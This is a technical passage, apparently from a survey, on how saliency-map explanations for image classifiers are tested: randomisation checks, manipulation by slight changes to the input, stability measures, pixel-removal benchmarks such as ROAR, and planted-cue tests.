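- **Deconvolution:** it also discards the negative output weights, but it ignores which filters responded. It adds up all four +1 copies and gets (0, 0).

With truly random weights the cancellation is incomplete, so the gradient and deconvolution produce noise. If the network has pooling, however, deconvolution redraws the picture too. The largest activation in a neighbourhood nearly always comes from a filter that responded, so the recorded positions of these maxima restore the missing information. This fits deconvolution's earlier failure in a network without pooling.

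The small size of the filters also matters, because a filter that covers few pixels can point in few directions, and a modest number of random filters will cover them. Nie and colleagues got a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters. When they replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected one, they got noise, and even 70,000 units did not match the quality they had reached with 64 convolutional filters.

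Training changes the map somewhat. Filters in a trained network's first layer respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Guided backpropagation then redraws the part of the picture determined by the trained convolutional layers. But the choice of category makes almost no difference. On VGG-16, a widely used classifier, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two random categories on each of 10,000 pictures, and the plain gradient's maps differed far more than those of guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but barely changed the guided backpropagation map.

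Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the guided backpropagation map, which conflicts with the pictures in Adebayo and colleagues' paper. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in that paper's code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged even after the randomisation reached the early layers. A reviewer had also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked exactly like the guided backpropagation maps beside them, although multiplying by Grad-CAM should have blanked out some areas. Sixt and colleagues' corrected maps still stay the same when the last layer is randomised. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on a network's early layers, but it is close to useless for explaining why the network chose one category over another.

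### How positive relevance forgets the category

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in several methods that Adebayo and colleagues had not reported as failing. One is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions, so the shares for each layer form a matrix with no negative numbers. The basic rule described earlier doesn't have this weakness.

Imagine a network with two units in every layer. Unit 1 passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second. Unit 2 passes on 0.4 and 0.6. Written as a matrix, with one column for each upper unit, this is

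M = [ 0.7  0.4 ; 0.3  0.6 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Let the output units stand for "dog" and "cat", and let every layer have the same shares. An explanation of "dog" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "cat" with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Explaining "dog", from (1, 0) | Explaining "cat", from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
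| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

The gap between the explanations shrinks to three tenths of its size at every layer. After four layers the two columns of the combined matrix are nearly the same, and anything multiplied by that matrix points in nearly the same direction. A matrix has rank one if all its columns lie along a single direction. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of matrices without negative entries converges to a rank-one matrix, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

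Negative numbers can prevent this. If the 0.4 in the example becomes −0.4, the two explanations after four layers are about (−0.07, 0.24) and (−0.32, −0.15), which point in quite different directions.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence gets. They sent random relevance, instead of a category, back through the network and compared the results from different starting points using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Nearly all the methods with modified backward rules reached at least 0.99. The positive-only variant had practically converged even in a six-layer network. Sixt and colleagues also explained a randomly chosen category instead of the correct one. The resulting maps had an SSIM close to 1 with the originals for the converging methods, and 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

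Among the methods with their own backward rules, only DeepLIFT avoided this failure. Its rules let positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as their theory predicted. In this field, the reason a method fails is often unknown. Here they identified a cause, removed the protection against it and reproduced the failure, which is unusually good evidence for their explanation.

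The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which is not a plain product of matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) presents a theory that covers both guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation under milder assumptions.

Some repairs have improved a method's results on the test without fixing the underlying problem. Other researchers had combined the basic relevance rule in the final layers with a rule that separates positive and negative contributions in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, the maps this combination produced changed, but mostly in the brightness of each region. The details within each region stayed the same because the convolutional layers still converged.

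Whether this matters depends on the use. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that applied the positive-only variant to brain scans to look for evidence of Alzheimer's disease. They accept that low-level detail may be enough there, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain no evidence for a competing category.

### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures could have produced some of the failures. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network will highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. The maps will then be similar even if the saliency method is good. Most ImageNet photographs also have one main object near the centre.

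They describe this as confounding. The task determines both which pictures the researcher looks at and what the trained network has learned, so a comparison on one ordinary task can't separate the effect of the network from the effect of the pictures. They therefore designed tasks on which a trained network would have to use different parts of the picture from a random one.

In one experiment, they deleted the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network, even on ordinary complete digits. In another, some pictures contained both a digit and a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each to 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the object that each network was trained to name. They also pasted together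 pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of categories and ignore the other. The maps covered both halves before this training and only the espresso afterwards.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass a fairer version of the test. Their evidence is example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores, but it does refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores training altogether.

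Their results need not conflict with those of Nie and colleagues. A network that has learned to ignore baboons can filter them out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation does depend on those layers. The experiments compared differently trained networks, rather than one network's explanations for two categories in the same picture, which is where guided backpropagation does worst. So a method can reflect some of what a network has learned and still fail to explain a particular answer.

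Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a saliency method that is independent of the network. They object that, on suitable tasks, this requirement is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

### The best score goes to noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with the fact that two ways of evaluating maps give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation score badly on the randomisation test. But when the group blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell, these methods clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, on average over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Several members of the group had a stake in the answer because they had helped to invent layer-wise relevance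 propagation, but their main arguments are mathematical, so readers can check them.

One argument concerns SSIM. For two patches A and B, the formula contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the scores vary within each patch, σ_AB measures how far they rise and fall together, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009. If the two patches share some structure, with σ_AB = 0.02, the factor is about 0.51. If they are unrelated noise, σ_AB is 0 and the factor is about 0.01.

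In the randomisation test, low similarity counts as a good result, so a program that ignores the network and prints new random dots each time would get an almost perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues had found that noise scores close to 0, which reassured them that high scores were meaningful, but this also meant that noise alone can produce a low score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so some of the gradient's success on the test may come from its graininess rather than its dependence on the weights.

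Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers may change the network less than people assume. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either. The lake should therefore score near zero both before and after the randomisation, and a method that keeps it there is representing the network faithfully.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, a classifier with such connections, and found that its outputs for the 1,000 categories still correlated strongly with the original ones. The explanation from layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed, and a very different one would have been wrong because the network still behaved almost as before.

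Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times stronger than those in the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it, according to Binder and colleagues' formula. A region that strongly excites the lower layers will therefore usually still dominate the output.

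These arguments explain why a good map might still partly resemble the original after randomisation. They are a weaker defence of a method that produces almost identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture, because that comparison involves no randomisation. Blurring has the usual drawback of tests on altered pictures, as Binder and colleagues admit. They recommend using the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map at all, and not to rank methods by their scores.

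### Revised tests and current use

Hedström and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. One of them, Smooth MPRT ("model parameter randomisation test"), averages each method's maps over many slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them. This removes much of the graininess, so noisy maps improve a method's score less.

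Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, rather than comparing the two maps directly. The map should concentrate on a few regions when the network is trained, but not when it is random. A program that printed random dots would not score well, since its output would be equally complex before and after randomisation. But this version relies on a new assumption, that explanations of random networks should be more complex, and the work on guided backpropagation suggests that random networks can produce quite orderly pictures.

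*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the randomisation test as a check of fidelity for saliency maps and other kinds of explanation, including those in words. Researchers now also use random networks as controls for probes and sparse autoencoders.

Studies from 2026 show how much the result of a randomisation test still depends on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a new variant of layer-wise relevance propagation by randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. The maps barely changed by rank correlation (about 1.00) or HOG (about 0.99), but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. A reader who saw only the SSIM would think the method depended on those layers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation and HOG but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

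*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar disagreement for a medical image classifier that produces its own explanations. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a failed test. But the rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches was 0.109, about chance level. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the lists (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although their rankings are opposite.

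Researchers can also design methods specifically to pass the test. One of the original reviewers had predicted that optimising for it would not advance the field much. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a method based on gradient times input whose maps go almost blank when any layer is random. That is better than a map that still shows the bird, but it doesn't establish that the method's maps are right for a working network.

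*GeoXplain* (2026), which explains the forecasts of the weather model Aurora, is more careful in its claims. Its maps faded completely as the randomisation reached the model's input layers. It also repeats the test on the fully randomised model with five sets of random weights. It concludes that the maps depend on what Aurora learned, but adds that passing the test does not by itself establish scientific validity. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

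Even "necessary" is a little too strong unless the researcher has checked that randomisation changed the network's behaviour, as the ResNet-34 case shows. A pass is evidence that something other than the photograph affects the map, but with SSIM that something could be noise. A failure is a reason to look for a cause. For guided backpropagation and the positive-only relevance rules, researchers found one in the backward rules. They confirmed it on trained networks by changing the category and getting nearly the same map.

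## Explanations that change while the prediction does not, 2017 to 2020

The randomisation tests detect maps that stay the same when the network changes. From 2017, several groups looked for the opposite fault, maps that change even though the network's answer does not.

### Moving the zero

Programmers can store the same photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, and adjust a network to suit either convention. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argued that this choice should not affect an explanation, a requirement they called input invariance.

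A network with one input computes 3x, so at x = 2 it outputs 6. If we record the same input as x′ = x + 10, the network 3x′ − 30 gives the same outputs as the first, including 6 at x′ = 12. The gradient is 3 in both cases, but gradient times input gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first network and 3 × 12 = 36 for the second.

The same trick works in a network of any size. If a first-layer unit computes w · x + b, and somebody adds a constant picture m to every input, then changing b to b − w · m cancels the addition:

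w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST digits, then built a second one for digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that its later layers received the same numbers as those of the first. Both classified 98.3% of digits correctly. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation did not. In the shifted pictures the white strokes have the value 0, so gradient times input gives them a score of 0 and puts all the importance on the background. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

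Integrated Gradients failed the test with a reference input of all zeros but passed when the reference was the darkest value in the dataset, because that value shifted with the images. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a faint hand-drawn cat added to every digit. A uniform reference could not compensate for this, and the map for a digit showed a cat. They point out that a person would notice the cat but might miss a similar distortion in a map for audio or text.

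The scores of 6 and 36 are arguably both correct. By completeness, Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and for the reference. The input gives 6 in both networks, but a reference of 0 gives 0 in the first and −30 in the second, so the differences are 6 and 36. If the user converts the reference along with the input, to x′ = 10, the second score becomes 3 × (12 − 10) = 6. Adding the cat to the reference would likewise remove it from the explanation, provided the user knew to do so. The test therefore shows how easily a user can choose the wrong reference, but it doesn't reveal an error in the formula.

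Invariance to a shift isn't always desirable either. If an input is the number of cigarettes a person smokes per day, zero means a non-smoker, and measuring how much smoking adds to a predicted risk requires a comparison with zero. The plain gradient passes the shift test only because it makes no comparison.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) keeps the requirement in a more careful form, in which an explanation should respect the symmetries of the model. For example, if sliding a picture sideways doesn't affect the model's answer, the attribution map should slide with the picture. Methods with a reference input can guarantee this only if the reference looks the same after the change, as a plain black image does. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, so that readers can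 see choices such as which reference was used.

### Invisible changes to a picture

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered the images while keeping the network fixed. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier labelled correctly and used the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients to rank the pixels by importance to the prediction. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels remained in the top 1,000.

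Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 picture would share about 2%, so the maps were far from arbitrary, and Ghorbani and colleagues say that random noise did not substantially change their overall shape. They also searched for changes of the same size that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted label, and these disturbed the maps more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, such a change moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

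They found the same weakness in influence functions, which explain an answer by ranking the training pictures by how much they contributed to it. In a test on 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five after the alteration.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched the map for a photograph of a cat. The alteration was too slight for most people to notice. They repeated this with 100 pictures for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. Every picture kept its label, and the network's whole list of outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. Unlike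 the shift test, this attack required no adjustment to the network.

### Why the gradient can turn so sharply

A network that outputs the brighter of two pixels can show the cause. It can compute this maximum, max(x₁, x₂), with a single ReLU as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the picture (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0). For (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). The two pictures look the same, but the gradient assigns all the importance to a different pixel in each.

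Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. The inputs that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always at right angles to that surface. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. On a circle of radius 10, a step of 0.1 turns the gradient by about half a degree. On a circle of radius 0.1, the same step turns it by 57 degrees. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, and Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version for smooth networks:

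change in the map ≤ largest curvature × distance moved along the surface

Here the map is the gradient scaled to length 1. In a ReLU network, the surface is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, where the curvature has no upper limit.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that this instability is worse for large pictures. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction changes the unit's sum by 1. If the unit instead had a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 would change the sum by only 0.1.

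The remedy that Dombrowski and colleagues suggest is to round off the corners. When computing the map, and only then, they replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

With a large β this is almost a ReLU, and with a small β it bends gently. In the two-pixel example, β = 1 gives nearly identical gradients of (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). On real networks, lowering β restored the original maps for manipulated pictures. Smoothed maps were much harder to manipulate, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing.

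For a network with one layer, they proved that this smoothing equals SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise and an unlimited number of copies. In their experiments SmoothGrad also made maps more stable, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, compared with one for softplus. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) found that SmoothGrad must add enough noise to have this benefit, and needs more noise to protect against larger changes to the input.

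### An unstable map of an unstable network

Ghorbani and colleagues raised the main objection to their own result. If a network responds differently to tiny changes in two nearly identical pictures, then their two different gradient maps are both correct, and the network is fragile rather than the maps. In the two-pixel example, the gradient map (1, 0) is exactly right for the picture (1.00, 0.99), because a small enough change to the second pixel has no effect. The smoothed map gives that pixel half the credit, so it describes a slightly different network.

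*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) makes the general point that a correct explanation of an unstable model must also be unstable, while a map that is the same for every picture is perfectly stable but worthless. Some methods in effect explain a smoother surrogate of the network, and *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between the two, which it calls the "explanation gap". But smoothing doesn't always reduce faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites one result in which averaging over a region drastically reduced it and another in which smoothing provably increased it under certain assumptions.

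The objection is right about the plain gradient, but it is a weaker defence than it seems. In these experiments the networks' outputs stayed steady while their response to a further tiny change shifted. A doctor who asks which part of a scan led to the answer "malignant" is not asking about changes too small to see. For that question, the smoothed answer in the two-pixel example is arguably better, since either pixel alone would keep the output near 1. The defence is also weaker for guided backpropagation, because it is hard to say what quantity its altered maps would correctly measure.

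In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model should see every influence on the output, including unstable ones. But if the goal is to use the model to learn about the world, explanations should be at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more so.

### A part of the score that the prediction ignores

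Most classifiers turn their category scores f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, asked what happens if one adds the same function g(x) to every score. The probabilities stay the same, but every score's gradient changes:

e^(fᵢ + g) ÷ Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^g e^(fᵢ) ÷ (e^g Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

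∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

Suppose the score for "dog" is 3x₁, the score for "cat" is x₂, and the term added to both, g, is 100x₃, where x₃ is a pixel in the corner. The corner pixel has no effect on the probabilities, but the gradient of the "dog" score becomes (3, 0, 100), so a gradient map shows the corner as by far the most important part of the picture. Implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with identical outputs must get identical maps, doesn't rule this out if "output" means the score, because the two networks' scores differ.

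The usual training error depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. This makes it puzzling that gradient maps of ordinary networks look at all sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the scores also contain information about how typical a picture is of its category, which the classifier doesn't need to choose between categories. They trained versions of one network to contain more or less of this information. The versions with more of it had cleaner gradients, which were better at identifying pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy.

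When they used the modified network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace for the original network, those gradients did better on this test than the original network's own. This is a problem for grading maps by such tests, because a map can do well even though it comes from a different network.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of raw scores. Their proof shows that a misleading g is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), altering a classifier in this way badly distorted the Grad-CAM maps for raw scores but left the maps for probabilities unchanged. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that developers can also train networks to have misleading explanations, and later work extended such manipulation to feature visualisations.

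Explaining the probability instead of the score removes g, for a reason that *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) makes explicit for Grad-CAM. Before the final ReLU, the map for the probability of category c is

p_c × Σ p_k × (score map for c − score map for k)

with the sum taken over all the other categories k. Whatever is common to all the score maps cancels in the subtraction. The drawback is that the map almost vanishes when the network is confident. If p_c is 0.999, the weights on the differences add up to about 0.001. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) therefore recommends probabilities in general but allows raw scores for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. In 2025 most methods of that family still used raw scores.

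Explanations based on probabilities can also be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a fine ripple, such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x), changes the training error by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by 10.

### Stability as a score

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turned stability into something researchers can measure. For an explanation method E and an input x, they look for the nearby input x′ that makes this ratio largest:

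‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested how much explanations change when an input is altered slightly. In the worst case they found for one photograph of a bull mastiff, the alteration lowered the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than the gradient methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not set a threshold for acceptable stability, because the right amount depends on the application.

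Many variants followed. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) compares the sensitivity of an explanation with that of the model, which partly answers the objection about unstable networks. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes relative measures, which divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, by the change in the network's internal activations or by the change in its outputs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) includes stability under random noise in a broader reliability score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats manipulable maps as a sign that attributions are not identifiable.

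Instability still motivates new methods, but a better stability score can mean very little. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients that spreads importance more evenly unless the gradients are strongly concentrated. On the classifier ResNet101, its maps changed about 8,000 times less than those of Integrated Gradients by one standard measure. Much of that gap comes from the size of the scores, since dividing every score by 1,000 also makes a map change 1,000 times less. On a relative measure, which corrects for size, the maps changed about 28 times less. On tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance, the new method beat its strongest rivals by only 0.44% on average. Myana and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness.

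Another approach is to change the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to mislead it. The maps became steadier when noise was added to the input, but less stable relative to changes in the network's outputs. Blurring the activations inside the network restored some of this second kind of stability, but ordinary networks still scored best on it on all three datasets. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 90.9% to about 81%. In a study, 65 people rated the maps from the blurred networks as more trustworthy, which is evidence that the maps are plausible.

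## Tests of whether a saliency map is right: removal, planted answers and users

A saliency map can change when the network's weights change, stay stable when the image barely changes, and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers have tested whether maps are right by erasing the pixels a map ranks highest, and by training networks to rely on a cue the researchers planted. A few have also tested whether people make better decisions with the maps than without them.

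### Deleting the top-ranked pixels

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, erasing the top-ranked ones first should quickly lower the network's confidence. A deletion curve plots that confidence against the number of pixels erased. An insertion curve plots the confidence as pixels are restored to an empty picture, most important first, so it rises quickly if the map is good.

Researchers usually reduce the curve to one number. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give a common version for deletion:

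score = 1/(L + 1) × sum of [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)] for k = 1 to L

where f is the network's confidence, x₀ is the original picture and xₖ is the picture after k deletions. The result is then averaged over many pictures. Suppose the confidence starts at 0.9, and three deletions guided by one map lower it to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The drops are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so the score is 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4. If a second map's deletions lower it only to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, that map scores 0.175.

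In this test, the network may fail on a photograph full of holes whichever pixels are missing. The same weakness made Sundararajan and colleagues turn to axioms. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured its effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the holes were unfamiliar.

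### Removing and retraining

Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), builds this retraining into the test. They compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets and replace the top-ranked pixels in each picture with the average colour. Then they train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. They do this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced, training five networks at each level. A larger fall in accuracy indicates that the method ranked the pixels better.

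Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 input numbers, only four of which were informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 uninformative numbers first. Accuracy still fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

They then compared saliency methods on three collections of photographs with two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking and an edge detector. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed, where lower is better:

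| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| At random | 63.53% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using plain gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, using plain gradients | 10.41% |

The first three methods, all widely used, did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but their figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of the random ranking when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not generally improve the results.

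The two winning methods are variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Squaring a single map without adding noise beat the random ranking only slightly. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the large gains, but they noticed that the winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture.

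That may be much of the answer, since a missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested the idea on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Under ROAR, the paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, which produces smooth patches, but about equally well after the method's maps were smoothed. Smoothing a map adds no information about the network, so part of a ROAR score reflects the map's texture.

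The more basic objection is that retraining changes the network being explained. Suppose every picture contains the same cue on the left and on the right, and the network uses only the left one. A correct map highlights the left cue. When those pixels are removed, the retrained network learns to use the cue on the right, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular network uses. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a map traced a bird perfectly, removing the highlighted pixels would leave a bird-shaped gap that the network could use to identify the bird.

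Hooker and colleagues knew that cues could be duplicated and recommended testing several levels of removal, so that a sudden drop in accuracy would show when the last copy had gone. They also argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is a reasonable defence of good scores, but bad scores are harder to interpret, so the table doesn't prove that gradients misdescribe the network they come from.

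ROAR also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three training runs each, and had to leave out ImageNet because this already required 120 runs. It found that Integrated Gradients did poorly on CIFAR-10 despite satisfying completeness and sensitivity, and concluded that axioms cannot replace benchmarks.

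### The measures disagree

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether the measures that don't require retraining at least agree with one another. They scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test pictures, using one network trained on CIFAR-10. One measure deletes the most relevant pixels first. Another deletes the least relevant first, which should barely change the network's confidence if the map is good. A third, called faithfulness, deletes single pixels and correlates each pixel's score with the resulting drop in confidence.

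The two orders of deletion gave opposite rankings of the methods. Gradient times input ranked best when deletion started with the most relevant pixels and replaced them with the average colour. It ranked worst when deletion started with the least relevant pixels, and there the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues attributed this partly to the images. An edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those destroys little information. Painting over the pixels along an edge changes the contrast but doesn't remove the edge.

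Replacing deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour also changed the ranking, putting SHAP first. The rankings varied from picture to picture as well. On a scale where 1 means every picture gives the same ranking and 0 means agreement is at chance level, the most consistent measure reached 0.48. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network, so they present these results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

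Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "unimportant" as applied to features. In the example of the duplicated cue, the right-hand cue is unimportant to the trained network, which ignores it. But each cue is informative about the category by itself, and neither is needed for good predictions, because the other can replace it. Gradients describe the trained network, while ROAR is closer to measuring what good predictions require. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods target the same meaning.

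### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by deciding in advance what the network will rely on. They add an artificial cue to the training data, check that the network has learned to use it, and see whether the maps highlight it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified backgrounds with no animal in them as bird or dog with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. They compared the maps from 15 saliency methods with an ideal map that covered the whole background and left out the animal, using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomisation tests. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and random noise scored almost zero.

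The other two were SmoothGrad-Squared, at 0.063, and VarGrad, at 0.075, the clear winners under ROAR. The low scores may be partly due to SSIM, which compares the maps' texture as well as their location. The ideal map is also right only if the network ignored the animals completely, and the network's success on bare backgrounds doesn't establish that. Even so, two serious attempts to measure correctness ranked the same methods at opposite ends.

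Adebayo and colleagues reported higher scores, 0.78 to 0.98, with a second answer key, which weighted the ideal map by the map for the bare background. This is weaker evidence, because the key depends partly on the method being tested. They concluded that the methods can reveal a background cue. To test whether the maps also reveal mislabelled training pictures, they swapped 10% of the labels and compared the maps for the affected pictures with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so somebody looking for labelling errors would have seen little difference.

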